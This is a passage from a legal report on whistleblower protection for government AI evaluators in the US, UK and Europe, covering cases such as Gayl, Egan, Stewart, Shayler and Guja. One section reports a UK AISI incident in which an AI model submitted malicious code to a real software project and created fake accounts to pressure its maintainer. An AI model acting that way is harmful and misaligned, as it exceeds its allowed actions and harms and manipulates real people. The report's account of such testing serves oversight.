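Most civilians at the Defense Department have the same whistleblower rights as CAISI's civil servants. But many need a security clearance to do their jobs, and the MSPB cannot decide whether an agency took a clearance away in retaliation. Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marine Corps, spent about a year on leave after the Corps suspended his clearance. The WPA does not cover soldiers or contractors, who depend on other laws.

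### The request for mine-resistant vehicles

In February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles, known as MRAPs. In June the Marine Corps decided to send better-armoured Humvees instead, and in August its development command at Quantico, Virginia, stopped processing the request. Bombs that exploded underneath vehicles were becoming more common, and the Humvees gave poor protection against them.

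Gayl, a retired Marine major, volunteered to work in Iraq in 2006 and saw the casualties there. He told the U.S. House of Representatives in 2009 that his supervisors had silenced him when he tried to warn the defense secretary's office, so he went to the offices of Senators Joe Biden and Christopher Bond. He also gave the press a copy of the 2005 request. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon whistleblower Franz Gayl is reinstated*, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the vehicles the Pentagon's top purchase in 2007, partly because of news reports about Gayl's complaints.

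An audit by the department's inspector general in December 2008 confirmed only part of his account. According to Stars and Stripes' *Probe Marine Corps officials abandoned urgent 2005 request for MRAPs* (2008), the inspector general found that officials had abandoned the request, but as an unintended result of the Humvee decision. Gayl had blamed officials who wanted to protect the budgets of other programmes. An evaluator could easily make a similar mistake, measuring a danger correctly but misjudging why superiors ignored it. The WPA requires only a reasonable belief, so an evaluator who made that mistake need not lose its protection.

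### How Gayl lost his clearance and got it back

The Corps took milder measures first, reprimanding Gayl for emailing a senior commander outside his chain of command and proposing to suspend him for meeting congressional staff. The OSC rejected all three complaints he made. In December 2009, while investigators were looking into Gayl's conduct, his lawyer told the Associated Press (2009) that Gayl still had access to secret material.

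By October 2010 the Marine Corps had suspended Gayl's clearance and put him on paid leave. It alleged that he had improperly plugged a thumb drive into a restricted computer. His lawyers gave a different account in the Government Accountability Project's *Marine Corps About-Faces on Security Clearance*. They said the Corps had accused him of failing to hand over a drive that he did not have, and that the manufacturer could not find the drive's serial number in its records.

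In September 2011 the Corps moved to stop Gayl's pay. Carolyn Lerner, who had recently become Special Counsel, asked the MSPB on October 7 for a 45-day stay. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Seeks Quick Action to Protect Two Public Health and Safety Whistleblowers* (2011) conceded that the board could not hear a challenge to the clearance suspension, but argued that it could still decide whether the unpaid suspension was retaliation. The board granted the stay on October 13, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the unpaid suspension was retaliatory. A stay requires much less proof than a final ruling, so the board's decision did not establish that Gayl would have won.

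On November 7 the Navy office that decides clearances ruled that Gayl was eligible again, though it criticised him for disregarding his supervisor and breaking security procedures. The Corps then cancelled the unpaid suspension.

The dispute ended in a settlement on September 25, 2014, after two and a half years of mediation. Gayl kept his job, received an award and joined a team writing the Corps's whistleblower policy, according to Marine Corps Times' *MRAP whistleblower scores victories in settlement with Marine Corps* (2014). The parties did not release the settlement's text. The Center for Public Integrity reported that his clearances were "not fully restored" and that his superiors could still have someone accompany him in rooms with classified material. This is compatible with the 2011 decision, because access to classified material depends on a "need to know" as well as on eligibility.

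Gayl lost his access again in 2021, after he published two articles about Taiwan in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. The Dissenter's *Pentagon Whistleblower Under Investigation For Trying To Prevent War With China* presents this as more retaliation. The case for retaliation is much weaker this time, because the articles opposed a policy and did not reveal a danger, and writing for a foreign government's newspaper raises a real security question.

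### Why the MSPB could not judge the clearance

The obstacle in Gayl's case came from the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal convictions, some of which he had not disclosed, and a past drinking problem. His job required a clearance, so the Navy dismissed him. By 5 votes to 3, the Court held that the MSPB could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one and whether the dismissal followed the correct procedure, but not whether the denial was justified.

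Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that a clearance decision predicts what someone may do, and that outsiders cannot judge how much risk an agency should accept. Officials may grant a clearance only when it is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so an employee who has done nothing wrong can be denied one, for example because they have close relatives in a hostile country. Any serious doubt in a clearance case counts against the employee, whereas in a WPA case the agency has the heavier burden of proof.

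In *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000), the Federal Circuit applied the Egan rule to a whistleblower, although Egan himself was not one. It held that the MSPB could not consider a claim that an agency had suspended a clearance in retaliation. If the Defense Department dismissed an evaluator for "poor performance" after the evaluator gave a warning, it would have to prove that it would have done so without the warning. But if it revoked the evaluator's clearance first, it would mainly have to show that the job required one.

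An agency can also end an employee's clearance by first taking away the work that requires it. Bunnatine Greenhouse, a contracting official at the Army Corps of Engineers, objected to a $7 billion contract that a Halliburton subsidiary won without competition. She told the same 2009 hearing that the Corps had removed her from contracting work and then withdrawn her Top Secret clearance because her new duties did not require it. If CAISI moved an evaluator off classified testing, the evaluator could lose a clearance in the same way and might be unable to return to that work even if a judge reversed the transfer.

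### Rulings since *Egan*

Courts have mostly extended the rule. In *Berry v. Conyers* (2012), a Federal Circuit panel applied it to decisions about who may hold a "sensitive" post, even one without access to classified information. The full court agreed the next year. An evaluator who runs only unclassified tests could therefore have the same problem if the Defense Department designates the job as sensitive.

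In October 2024, the D.C. Circuit went further in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*, holding that *Egan* barred even Lee's constitutional claims. The FBI had revoked his clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, then fired him. He alleged that the real reasons were his race, national origin and things he had said. In that court, an evaluator fired for writing an op-ed might win a First Amendment case, but could lose it if the agency had responded to the op-ed by revoking the evaluator's clearance instead.

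In April 2026, in *Shiba v. Mullin* (published by FindLaw), another appeals court barred a retaliation claim about a stalled clearance. The employee argued that the agency's stated reason was a pretext, but the judges said they could not decide this without judging the clearance decision itself.

The one narrow opening is *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), in which the D.C. Circuit allowed a discrimination claim against colleagues who knowingly give false information to the security office, because a court can examine their lie without reviewing the office's decision. An evaluator whose supervisor had invented a security breach could try the same argument, but would need proof that the supervisor knew the report was false. It is also unclear whether the MSPB would accept it in a WPA case.

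Witnesses at the 2009 hearing disagreed about whether Congress could change the rule. Louis Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Law Library of Congress, said the Supreme Court had only interpreted a statute in *Egan*, so Congress could write a different one. Robert Turner, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argued that the Constitution gives the president the final decision on access to classified information. The opinion contains support for both views. The Court traced the president's authority to the Constitution, but it also wrote that courts stay out of such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

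Fisher's reading seems better for a law aimed only at retaliation, because a judge could examine an official's motive without deciding whom the government should trust. The *Shiba* judges replied that motive and merits are hard to separate, which is a fair objection. In 2023 a group of advocates asked Congress to allow court review of clearance decisions, according to *Whistleblower Advocates to Congress Overturn Navy v. Egan* (2023), a page from the nonprofit Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

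### An appeal inside the agency

Congress has provided a weaker remedy. Section 3341(j) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code forbids officials to deny, suspend or revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure to certain recipients. These include supervisors, the agency head, inspectors general and the director of national intelligence, but not the press. The section covers disclosures about a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if the employee made them as part of the job. Nothing in its main prohibition authorises action against the clearance of someone who lawfully informs Congress.

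An employee has 90 days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the agency that made the decision. Any further review also stays within the executive branch. Employees cannot appeal a suspension during an investigation if it lasts a year or less. The agency head can extend that period by certifying that a longer suspension is needed to prevent imminent harm to national security. Gayl's suspension lasted about thirteen months, so under this rule he could have spent nearly all of it without a right to appeal.

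Suppose a civilian at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office makes the water-utility finding on an unclassified system. The evaluator reports it to the inspector general on the first day and to a newspaper on the sixth. The WPA could protect the evaluator's job after both disclosures. But suppose a supervisor then reports the evaluator for copying test logs to a portable drive, and the security office suspends the evaluator's clearance. Section 3341(j) helps only if the suspension was retaliation for the report to the inspector general, and the supervisor could truthfully say that the newspaper article was the reason.

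The evaluator should therefore report internally first and leave the logs where they are. Even a minor breach of the security rules would give the agency a reason to suspend the evaluator's clearance, and a court is unlikely to question that reason.

### Soldiers

Service members' main protection is the Military Whistleblower Protection Act (10 U.S.C. § 1034). It forbids anyone to restrict their lawful communications with a member of Congress or an inspector general, and it bans reprisals for those communications, whatever their subject.

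The act adds recipients for disclosures about listed problems, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They include anyone in the chain of command, military auditors and investigators, courts, and other people designated by regulation, but not journalists.

A service member who suffers a reprisal complains to an inspector general, normally within a year. The investigation is supposed to take no more than 180 days but can overrun. The service member can then ask a military board to correct their record and can appeal to the secretary of defense. A judge may review the board's decision but will usually defer to it, and courts have not allowed service members to sue for damages under the act. But retaliation has been a crime under military law since 2019, so an officer who punishes a whistleblower could in theory face a court-martial.

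An army officer who makes the unclassified water-utility finding can write to an inspector general and a member of Congress on the first day. A commander could not lawfully forbid this. The message should leave out the developer's trade secrets, because the act protects only lawful communications. In the classified version, the officer faces the same limits as a civilian on which systems to use and whom to tell.

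The same order could lawfully stop the officer from speaking to a newspaper. Violating a general order or regulation can bring up to two years' confinement and dismissal from the service, even if the information is unclassified. The First Amendment is unlikely to protect the officer, because the Supreme Court held in *Parker v. Levy* (1974) that the military's need for obedience justifies limits on speech that would be unlawful for civilians. In 2021 Stuart Scheller, a Marine lieutenant colonel, posted videos demanding accountability for the withdrawal from Afghanistan. He pleaded guilty at a court-martial, which reprimanded him and took $5,000 of his pay. A civilian evaluator fired for a disclosure like Robert MacLean's might get the job back, but an officer could be prosecuted for it.

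### Contractors and research-centre staff

Two similar statutes protect people who work for the government's contractors and grant recipients. Section 4701 of Title 10 covers Defense Department and NASA contracts, and section 4712 of Title 41 covers most others. Staff at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a Pentagon-funded research centre, would normally come under the first, and staff at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under the second. Both laws protect disclosures to:

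- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee;
- an inspector general;
- the Government Accountability Office;
- a federal employee who oversees or manages the contract or grant at the relevant agency;
- the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency;
- a court or grand jury;
- a manager or other employee of the contractor who is responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct.

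The laws cover gross mismanagement, abuse of authority and violations of law only if they relate to a federal contract or grant. They also cover gross waste of federal money and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The wording does not require the danger to relate to a contract, which helps an evaluator whose complaint is about a private company's model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes widening this test to protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would help with dangers that are grave but hard to call "specific".

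The evaluator's employer must still have a qualifying contract or grant. Federal law distinguishes cooperative research agreements from procurement contracts, so if a nonprofit works with CAISI under a cooperative research agreement and has no federal grant, its employees may have no protection under either statute. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover some of the people these laws do not protect.

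Suppose an employee of a private firm testing the model under a CAISI contract makes the water-utility finding. Reporting it to a project manager may not qualify for protection unless that manager has a duty to deal with misconduct. The employee should write to the firm's compliance officer, CAISI's contract manager and the Commerce Department's inspector general on the first day. An email to the developer would not qualify, nor would one to CISA unless CISA managed the contract. A newspaper interview would not qualify even if it revealed no secrets, so the employee could not rely on MacLean's case.

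If the firm fires the employee for a protected report, the employee has three years to complain to the inspector general. The burdens of proof are the same as under the WPA. If the agency refuses a remedy or takes more than 210 days, the employee can sue the firm in federal court and ask for a jury. Civil servants have long wanted that right. At the 2009 hearing Teresa Chambers, the dismissed Park Police chief, called access to juries the "single biggest reform" Congress could make.

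A firm that depends on CAISI for business might remove an employee at an official's request. Under the statutes as they stood in 2024, this was still an illegal reprisal unless the official had issued a mandatory directive and had the authority to do so. These laws do not protect the firm itself if the agency later gives the work to someone else.

Contractors can also lose their clearances. Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction* describes a ruling that *Egan* barred a court from reviewing a contractor employee's retaliation claim under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government. Firms could use the same defence against claims under the contractor statutes.

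But the defence does not cover every kind of security approval. In April the Ninth Circuit (2026) upheld a jury's verdict for a security officer at Idaho National Laboratory. The company that runs the laboratory had revoked his fitness-for-duty certificate and fired him because he used prescription pain medication. The judges rejected the company's argument that the certificate was equivalent to a clearance. An evaluator at a national laboratory who lost a site certificate or a building pass, but not a clearance, could cite that decision.

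Neither contractor statute protects an intelligence agency's contractor staff when they disclose information about the agency's activities or something they discovered while working for it. Separate, weaker rules cover both these staff and the agency's own employees. A firm might test models for both CAISI and the NSA, so an employee should check which contract paid for the test before deciding whom to tell.

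## Josie Stewart and David Shayler: civil servants in the United Kingdom

In the United States, an evaluator's rights depend on which of several statutes covers the job, while the United Kingdom has one main law, the Employment Rights Act 1996. It protects civil servants, private employees and most contractors' staff on the same terms, but excludes the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official who gave the BBC information about the evacuation of Kabul, won a case against the government under the act in 2025. David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, was prosecuted for his disclosures to a newspaper, and in 2002 the country's highest court refused to let him argue that he had acted in the public interest. An evaluator at UK AISI could be in either position, depending mainly on how closely the work involves the intelligence agencies.

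### Stewart's interview with the BBC

After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Stewart volunteered to work in the Foreign Office's crisis centre. Another official, Raphael Marshall, resigned and told a parliamentary committee that the department's handling of the evacuation had been chaotic. The foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, called his evidence inaccurate. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, said it was "complete nonsense" that he had intervened to give an animal charity priority. Stewart believed Marshall was right. In December 2021 she gave the BBC an anonymous interview, and she sent a journalist two emails marked "official sensitive", according to the Law Gazette.

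The journalist posted pictures of the emails online, and they showed enough of Stewart's email address to identify her. The Foreign Office suspended her, withdrew her security clearance and then dismissed her in 2022 because it had no job at her grade that she could do without clearance.

The employment tribunal held that Stewart had acted reasonably in going to the BBC, as Markson (2025) reported in *Ex-FCDO official wins 'landmark' whistleblowing case*. Its main reasons were that Marshall had already made the allegations public and that ministers were publicly disputing them. The tribunal also thought Stewart could reasonably expect a poor reception if she raised the same concerns inside the department, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Blowing the whistle to the media*.

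Hall reports in *Afghanistan evacuation whistleblower wins unfair dismissal case against FCDO* that Stewart's claim about her clearance succeeded, but her claims about the suspension and for "automatic" unfair dismissal failed. Automatic unfair dismissal requires the disclosure to be the main reason for the dismissal. The tribunal found her dismissal unfair on the ordinary test because the department had never considered her argument that she was a whistleblower. BBC News' *Kabul evacuation whistleblower wins unfair dismissal case* reported that the tribunal left compensation to a later hearing.

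The ruling on her clearance is especially useful to evaluators. The Foreign Office had argued that whistleblowing rights do not entitle people with a record of leaking to a clearance. If the tribunal had agreed, a department could have avoided the act by withdrawing the clearance first, which is roughly what American agencies can do since *Egan*. But an employment tribunal's decisions do not bind other tribunals, and a higher court could still accept the Foreign Office's argument.

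The Employment Tribunal heard part of the case in private because of orders it made on the government's national-security application, and it gives its reasons for those orders in *Ms C Stewart v Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2023). The case was also slow. The main hearing ended in May 2024, and Stewart, in *Protecting public interest whistleblowers*, describes waiting nine months for the judgment, which had to go to a minister for possible redactions before she could see it.

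In November 2023 the tribunal had also made Stewart remove passages from her witness statement, because parliamentary privilege stops courts from questioning what people say in Parliament. Transparency International UK said this "critically undermines" the law on whistleblowing. If a minister told MPs that no tested model posed a serious danger, an evaluator could likewise have trouble using that statement to justify going to the press. A minister's remarks on television would be easier to use.

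### The conditions in the Employment Rights Act

To meet section 43B, a worker must disclose information and reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several listed problems. These include crimes, breaches of legal obligations and deliberate concealment. The list also includes past, present or "likely" danger to anyone's health or safety, as the Employment Tribunal (2023) set out in one of its rulings on Stewart's case.

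That wording suits the water-utility finding better than the American test does, because it applies regardless of who created the danger. An evaluator would therefore largely avoid the problem Eileen McCarthy had in the United States, where judges doubted whether the law covered purely private misconduct.

The word "likely" could be a problem, though. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal considering another item on the list read it as "more probable than not", and an evaluator cannot honestly say that criminals will probably use this model to poison a town's water. But the act's test is whether someone is likely to be endangered, not whether they are likely to be hurt. People who depend on a plant that any customer of the model could take over are arguably in danger before anyone attacks it.

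The remaining conditions depend on who receives the information. The National Archives' *O Argence-Lafon v Ark Syndicate Management Limited*, a 2025 appeal judgment, notes that the recipient determines whether a "qualifying" disclosure is protected.

| Recipient | Section | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 43C | None |
| Another person or company responsible for the problem | 43C | The worker reasonably believes that the problem is mainly that person's or company's conduct or responsibility |
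| Lawyer, for legal advice | 43D | None |
| Minister | 43E | Only for staff of bodies to which ministers make appointments under an act |
| Regulator or other person on an official list | 43F | The subject falls within the recipient's remit, and the worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true |
| Anyone else, including the press | 43G | Belief in substantial truth, no personal gain, one of three further grounds, and reasonable in all the circumstances |
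| Anyone, about an "exceptionally serious" failure | 43H | Belief in substantial truth, no personal gain, and reasonable in all the circumstances |

As the second row shows, a UK evaluator who tells a developer about the developer's own model is protected on almost the same terms as one who tells a supervisor, provided that the disclosure is not a crime. American evaluators lack this protection. If UK AISI disciplined an evaluator for the unauthorised contact, it could be acting unlawfully.

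MPs have been on the official list since 2014, but only for subjects within another listed body's remit. The list appears to have no regulator for frontier AI as such, so the evaluator would have to argue that the danger fell within the remit of, for example, the Health and Safety Executive, which deals with risks to the public from people's work. That argument seems fair if the danger is an attack on a water plant, though nobody has tested it.

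Linklaters describes the media as a last resort. Under section 43G, a worker can go to the press only if one of three conditions is met: they reasonably expect retaliation for reporting internally or to a listed regulator, no listed regulator exists and they expect the employer to conceal evidence, or they have already reported much the same information. The evaluator in the example meets the third condition because they sent a supervisor a written report. The tribunal would then decide whether going to the press was reasonable. It would consider how serious the danger was, whether it was still to come, what the employer had done about it and whether the evaluator had followed internal procedures.

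A tribunal must also consider whether the disclosure breaches a duty of confidentiality that the employer owes to someone else. UK AISI owes such a duty to developers that lend it unreleased models, which would count against the evaluator but would not decide the case. The act sets no waiting period, but an article on the eighth day, after a second written warning had gone unanswered, would look much more reasonable than one on the second day.

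Stewart's victory is of limited help to the evaluator because some of her information was already public, while none of the evaluator's is. The cases would be more alike if ministers announced that the model was safe. Stewart also relied, in the alternative, on section 43H, which does not require an earlier report, and an evaluator with a finding this serious should do the same.

Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between worker and employer, including a confidentiality agreement, that purports to prevent a protected disclosure. But section 43B(3) denies protection to anyone who "commits an offence" by making the disclosure, however reasonable it was, so protection can depend on whether the disclosure breaks official secrets law.

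### Why the Lords refused Shayler a public-interest defence

A newspaper published a series of articles by Shayler on 24 August 1997, the day after he left the country, according to LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*. He later returned and was indicted under the Official Secrets Act 1989 on three counts of disclosing documents and information. The judge ruled before the trial that Shayler could not use a public-interest defence, and Shayler appealed to the House of Lords, then the highest court.

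In the House of Lords' *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002), Lord Bingham found it clear from the wording of the act that the prosecution did not have to prove the disclosures had caused damage, and that proving they had done good was no defence. *Regina v Shayler*, a summary of the earlier appeal, notes that Parliament had discussed and rejected a public-good defence.

Shayler's better argument relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows governments to restrict speech for national security only as far as "necessary in a democratic society". He argued a total ban on disclosure could not be necessary. Lord Bingham answered that the ban was not total, because it covered only disclosures made without lawful authority, and Shayler had two lawful ways to proceed.

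Shayler could have taken his concerns to certain officials without permission, including the Attorney General and the police for suspected crimes, and ministers or a staff counsellor outside the service for other misconduct. He could also have asked MI5 for permission to tell a wider audience. If MI5 had refused, he could have challenged the refusal in court, where the judge would have had to consider whether it was proportionate as well as rational, but he would have had to stay silent if he lost.

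This reasoning depends on how well the official channels work. Officials might ignore a complaint, and a judge reviewing a refusal to authorize disclosure would probably defer to the agency on what the disclosure might reveal. Former staff may need permission even to show the material to their own lawyers. The Lords accepted that this permission should normally be available and suggested that a specially appointed lawyer might handle very sensitive evidence. In later cases, such as *Bucur and Toma v. Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights looked more closely at whether official channels work in practice.

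The High Court can hear an urgent case within days, so judicial review before the release might be possible. But the evaluator would first need a refusal to challenge in court, and the agency could use up most of the ten days by not replying.

In 2001 the Court of Appeal accepted that a defence of necessity could in principle apply to the act's offences if the defendant acted to prevent imminent death or serious injury and could describe the potential victims, even without naming them. Shayler could not meet that test. The House of Lords left open whether the defence was available and declined to endorse everything the Court of Appeal had said about it. An evaluator could at least describe the people a particular water plant supplies, but with no known plot to attack the plant, the danger may not count as imminent.

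No jury has settled whether necessity is a defence for leaking government secrets. Katharine Gun, a translator at the intelligence agency GCHQ, planned to argue necessity after leaking a memo about spying on United Nations diplomats before the Iraq war, but prosecutors dropped her case in 2004. Shayler was convicted in November 2002 and sentenced to six months in prison.

### What the Official Secrets Act 1989 forbids

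Section 1(1) imposes the absolute duty that Shayler broke. It applies to current and former members of the intelligence agencies and to "notified persons", whom a minister has told in writing that they are under the same duty. A minister can notify someone if their work is connected with the agencies and national security requires it. Notification lasts five years and can be renewed. Both groups commit an offence if they disclose any information about security or intelligence that they got through that work, even if it is harmless.

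The government defends this rule by arguing that readers give special weight to what insiders say, and that proving damage at trial would require prosecutors to reveal more secrets. The rule also reassures informants and foreign partners. These are decent reasons to be strict about most intelligence material, but they are weaker when the information concerns a commercial product and the insider wants to warn the people the product endangers. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, argues that British law still fails to protect people who disclose national-security information.

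Other Crown servants, a category that includes civil servants and soldiers, commit an offence only if the disclosure is damaging. So do government contractors. The information must also fall into a protected category:

- security and intelligence;
- defence;
- international relations;
- information useful for committing crime or avoiding detection.

Stricter rules apply to some material, such as information obtained by intercepting communications. For intelligence, damage means actual or likely harm to the agencies' work, while for crime it means that the disclosure leads to an offence or is likely to.

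Marking a document "Secret" does not by itself make disclosing it a crime. If UK AISI produced the water-utility finding alone, a plain warning that the model is dangerous might not be an offence. Publishing the attack code almost certainly would be, because someone would probably use it to commit a crime. Defendants also have a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had reasonable cause to believe that the disclosure would be damaging.

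A civil servant still cannot argue that the benefits of a disclosure outweighed the damage. If a warning harmed GCHQ's work and also saved a water system, the jury could consider only the harm. *Official secrets and the powerful disinfectant* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2011) describes the law as "heavily stacked" against people accused of leaking. However, the maximum sentence for these disclosure offences is two years, compared with ten under the main American provision, and most prosecutions need the Attorney General's consent.

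### Which rules apply to UK AISI's staff

The hardest cases involve work UK AISI does with GCHQ, whose National Cyber Security Centre advises the country on computer security. The act defines "security or intelligence" as the work of the agencies and work "in support of" them, and it includes information the agencies hold. If an evaluator tested the model at GCHQ's request, the result is probably intelligence information. If UK AISI ran the test for its own purposes and sent GCHQ a copy, the evaluator could argue that the original finding remained ordinary government information, but the act's wording makes that argument uncertain.

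The act also covers confidential information obtained from another state, and a court may infer likely damage from its confidentiality. A test report from CAISI could therefore be legally riskier to disclose than UK AISI's own report on the same model. The rule does not cover a developer's documents, because a developer is not a state.

| Evaluator | Official secrets | Protection from retaliation |
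|---|---|---|
| Civil servant at UK AISI, with no intelligence link | Offence only if the information is in a protected category and the disclosure is damaging | Yes, possibly including disclosures to the press |
| Civil servant testing in support of GCHQ | Offence if the disclosure damages GCHQ's work or is likely to | Yes, unless the disclosure is a crime |
| Notified civil servant | Offence to disclose any intelligence information from that work without authority | Yes for authorised internal reports; none for a criminal disclosure |
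| GCHQ officer on loan to UK AISI | The same absolute duty | Probably none |
| Soldier on loan to UK AISI | Damage test, plus military law | None under this act |
| Contractor, or secondee from a company or university | Usually the damage test | Usually yes |

GCHQ staff on loan to UK AISI may lack whistleblower protection, because the Employment Rights Act excludes "employment for the purposes of" GCHQ, MI5 or MI6. A secondee who spent two years working only for UK AISI might argue that the job served the institute's purposes, but GCHQ would still be the employer and would probably win. A secondee and an institute employee could then sign the same internal warning to the same manager, and only the institute employee would be protected. The secondee should agree in writing at the start which official to approach with a concern and who can authorise wider disclosure.

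Researchers seconded from AI developers have a different reason to be careful, because they would have a conflict of interest if they learned that a rival's model was dangerous. The law no longer requires good faith for protection, but a tribunal could cut compensation by up to a quarter if the disclosure was not made in good faith. Section 43G would not cover a disclosure made for personal gain.

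Leaking even unclassified information carries some criminal risk. Officials who abuse the public's trust can be convicted of misconduct in public office, which has a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The conduct must be seriously wrong and without reasonable excuse, so a careful warning would be unlikely to qualify. But if a court found that the evaluator had committed the offence by making the disclosure, section 43B(3) would also remove their employment protection.

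### What UK AISI publishes, and whether it has to

UK AISI has continued to publish serious findings since American officials reportedly told CAISI to stop. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, released in October 2026, describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The report also covers the institute's own mistakes in leaving internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The institute said no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

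On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run. The institute disclosed that the test had no active defenders and that a setup error had given the models extra access. It had withheld the models' names from its first results, in May 2024, but by the end of that year it and its American counterpart had published evaluations that named models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

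Such reports would help an evaluator in court, because an institute that regularly publishes hacking results for named models would find it harder to show that disclosing a similar plain-language conclusion was damaging. But both 2026 reports covered models the companies had already released, so they do not show that UK AISI would publish a warning about an unreleased model against the developer's wishes.

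No statute appears to require the institute to publish either kind. The government set it up inside a department without an act of Parliament, and ministers could order it to stop publishing. An evaluator who expects a report to appear eventually is therefore relying on a policy that can change. Anyone can request the institute's records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but the normal deadline for a reply is 20 working days. An absolute exemption covers information that comes from GCHQ or relates to it. Officials can also withhold material to protect national security or commercial interests, but they must first weigh the public interest in disclosure.

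### The Law Commission's proposals and the government's response

In *Protection of Official Data* (2020), the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended an independent statutory commissioner to receive and investigate concerns that staff could not lawfully make public. It also recommended a public-interest defence for anyone charged under the Official Secrets Act 1989, including journalists. Defendants would have to prove that it was in the public interest for the recipient to have the information and that the way they disclosed it was also in the public interest.

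The second requirement would push evaluators to go to the commissioner first. Giving a newspaper a short warning after the commissioner had failed to act would be much easier to defend than posting the whole test report online. With ten days left, though, much would depend on how quickly the commissioner could act and whether the office could contact the developer.

The same report's proposals would have made some prosecutions easier. Prosecutors would no longer have had to prove that a disclosure by an ordinary civil servant caused damage, and the offence would instead have depended on what the defendant knew or believed about the risk of harm. The report also called for longer maximum sentences for the most serious disclosures. A government that adopted those parts without the defence would leave evaluators worse off.

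The Home Office opposed the public-interest defence in a 2021 consultation, saying it could undermine efforts to prevent damaging disclosures. Officials worried that a defendant could do irreversible harm and justify it only afterwards. The risk is real, although a jury could consider the harm when deciding whether the defence applied. The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older espionage laws but left the 1989 act's disclosure offences in place. After Stewart's victory, Elizabeth Gardiner of the whistleblowing charity Protect called for an independent commissioner for the civil service, which would meet part of the Law Commission's aim without changing the criminal law.

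### The Public Office (Accountability) Bill

The government has put more effort into a different reform, the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which would require officials to be candid with inquiries and inquests. It is known as the Hillsborough law after the 1989 football stadium disaster in which 97 people died. MPs backed it unanimously on 14 July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Hillsborough law on transparency in public office unanimously backed by UK MPs* (2026). UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* showed it still in the House of Lords in late November.

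The duty of candour would apply only in dealings with an inquiry or investigation, although the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe it as "always on". Officials would have to notify the inquiry if they held relevant information and then help it as directed. Anyone who failed to comply, intending to impede the inquiry, could be imprisoned for up to two years. The duty would neither require UK AISI to warn the public about a model nor authorise an evaluator to do so.

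*Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*, a summary by the Labour MP Vaz, says that the bill expressly leaves the Official Secrets Act 1989 in force. Intelligence staff with relevant secret information would give it to the head of their agency. The head would have to pass it to the inquiry unless an application to restrict its disclosure was pending or the agency had asked for a statutory inquiry instead.

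Two other parts of the bill could affect the superiors who ignored the finding. One would make it an offence for officials to mislead the public intentionally or recklessly if they knew or should have known that their conduct was seriously improper. An official who told reporters that UK AISI had found no serious problems with the model could be at risk of prosecution, but one who said nothing probably would not be.

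The other part draws on a second Law Commission report from 2020 and replaces misconduct in public office with two narrower offences, one of which is breach of a duty to prevent death or serious injury. Prosecutors would first have to show that the superiors had such a duty, which is doubtful for officials who test products but have no legal power to stop a release. If the model were later used in an attack on a water plant and ministers ordered an inquiry, those officials would have to disclose the warning they had received before the release.

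## Guja v. Moldova and Bucur and Toma v. Romania: European law and the EU AI Office

David Shayler argued in 2002 that the European Convention on Human Rights protected his disclosures, and Britain's highest court disagreed. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 countries bound by the Convention, has since ruled for two government employees who went to the media, one of them from an intelligence service. Evaluators at UK AISI or a similar body in any of those countries can rely on these rulings. Officials of the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on frontier models, can use them only indirectly, because the EU has not joined the Convention.

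### A press officer and two letters

Iacob Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. In 2002 the office was investigating four police officers for ill-treating detainees, and the officers wrote to senior politicians asking for protection. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the deputy speaker of parliament forwarded their letter and asked in a note whether the deputy prosecutor general was "fighting crime or the police". The office later dropped the case.

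In January 2003, days after Moldova's president urged law-enforcement staff to resist such pressure, Guja sent a newspaper the note and a second letter. The second letter showed that one of the officers had an earlier conviction for abusing his power. Neither document was marked confidential. The office dismissed Guja in March.

The judges ruled unanimously that the dismissal violated Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression. They accepted that civil servants owe their employer a strong duty of discretion and should normally go to a superior first. But Moldova had no procedure for reporting wrongdoing at work, and the prosecutor general had known about the note for about six months without reacting. The court awarded Guja €10,000. He got his job back, but the office soon dismissed him again, and in 2018 the court found a second violation, as Weber reports in *Court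 rules on retaliation against Moldavian whistleblower*.

### The tapes from Romanian intelligence

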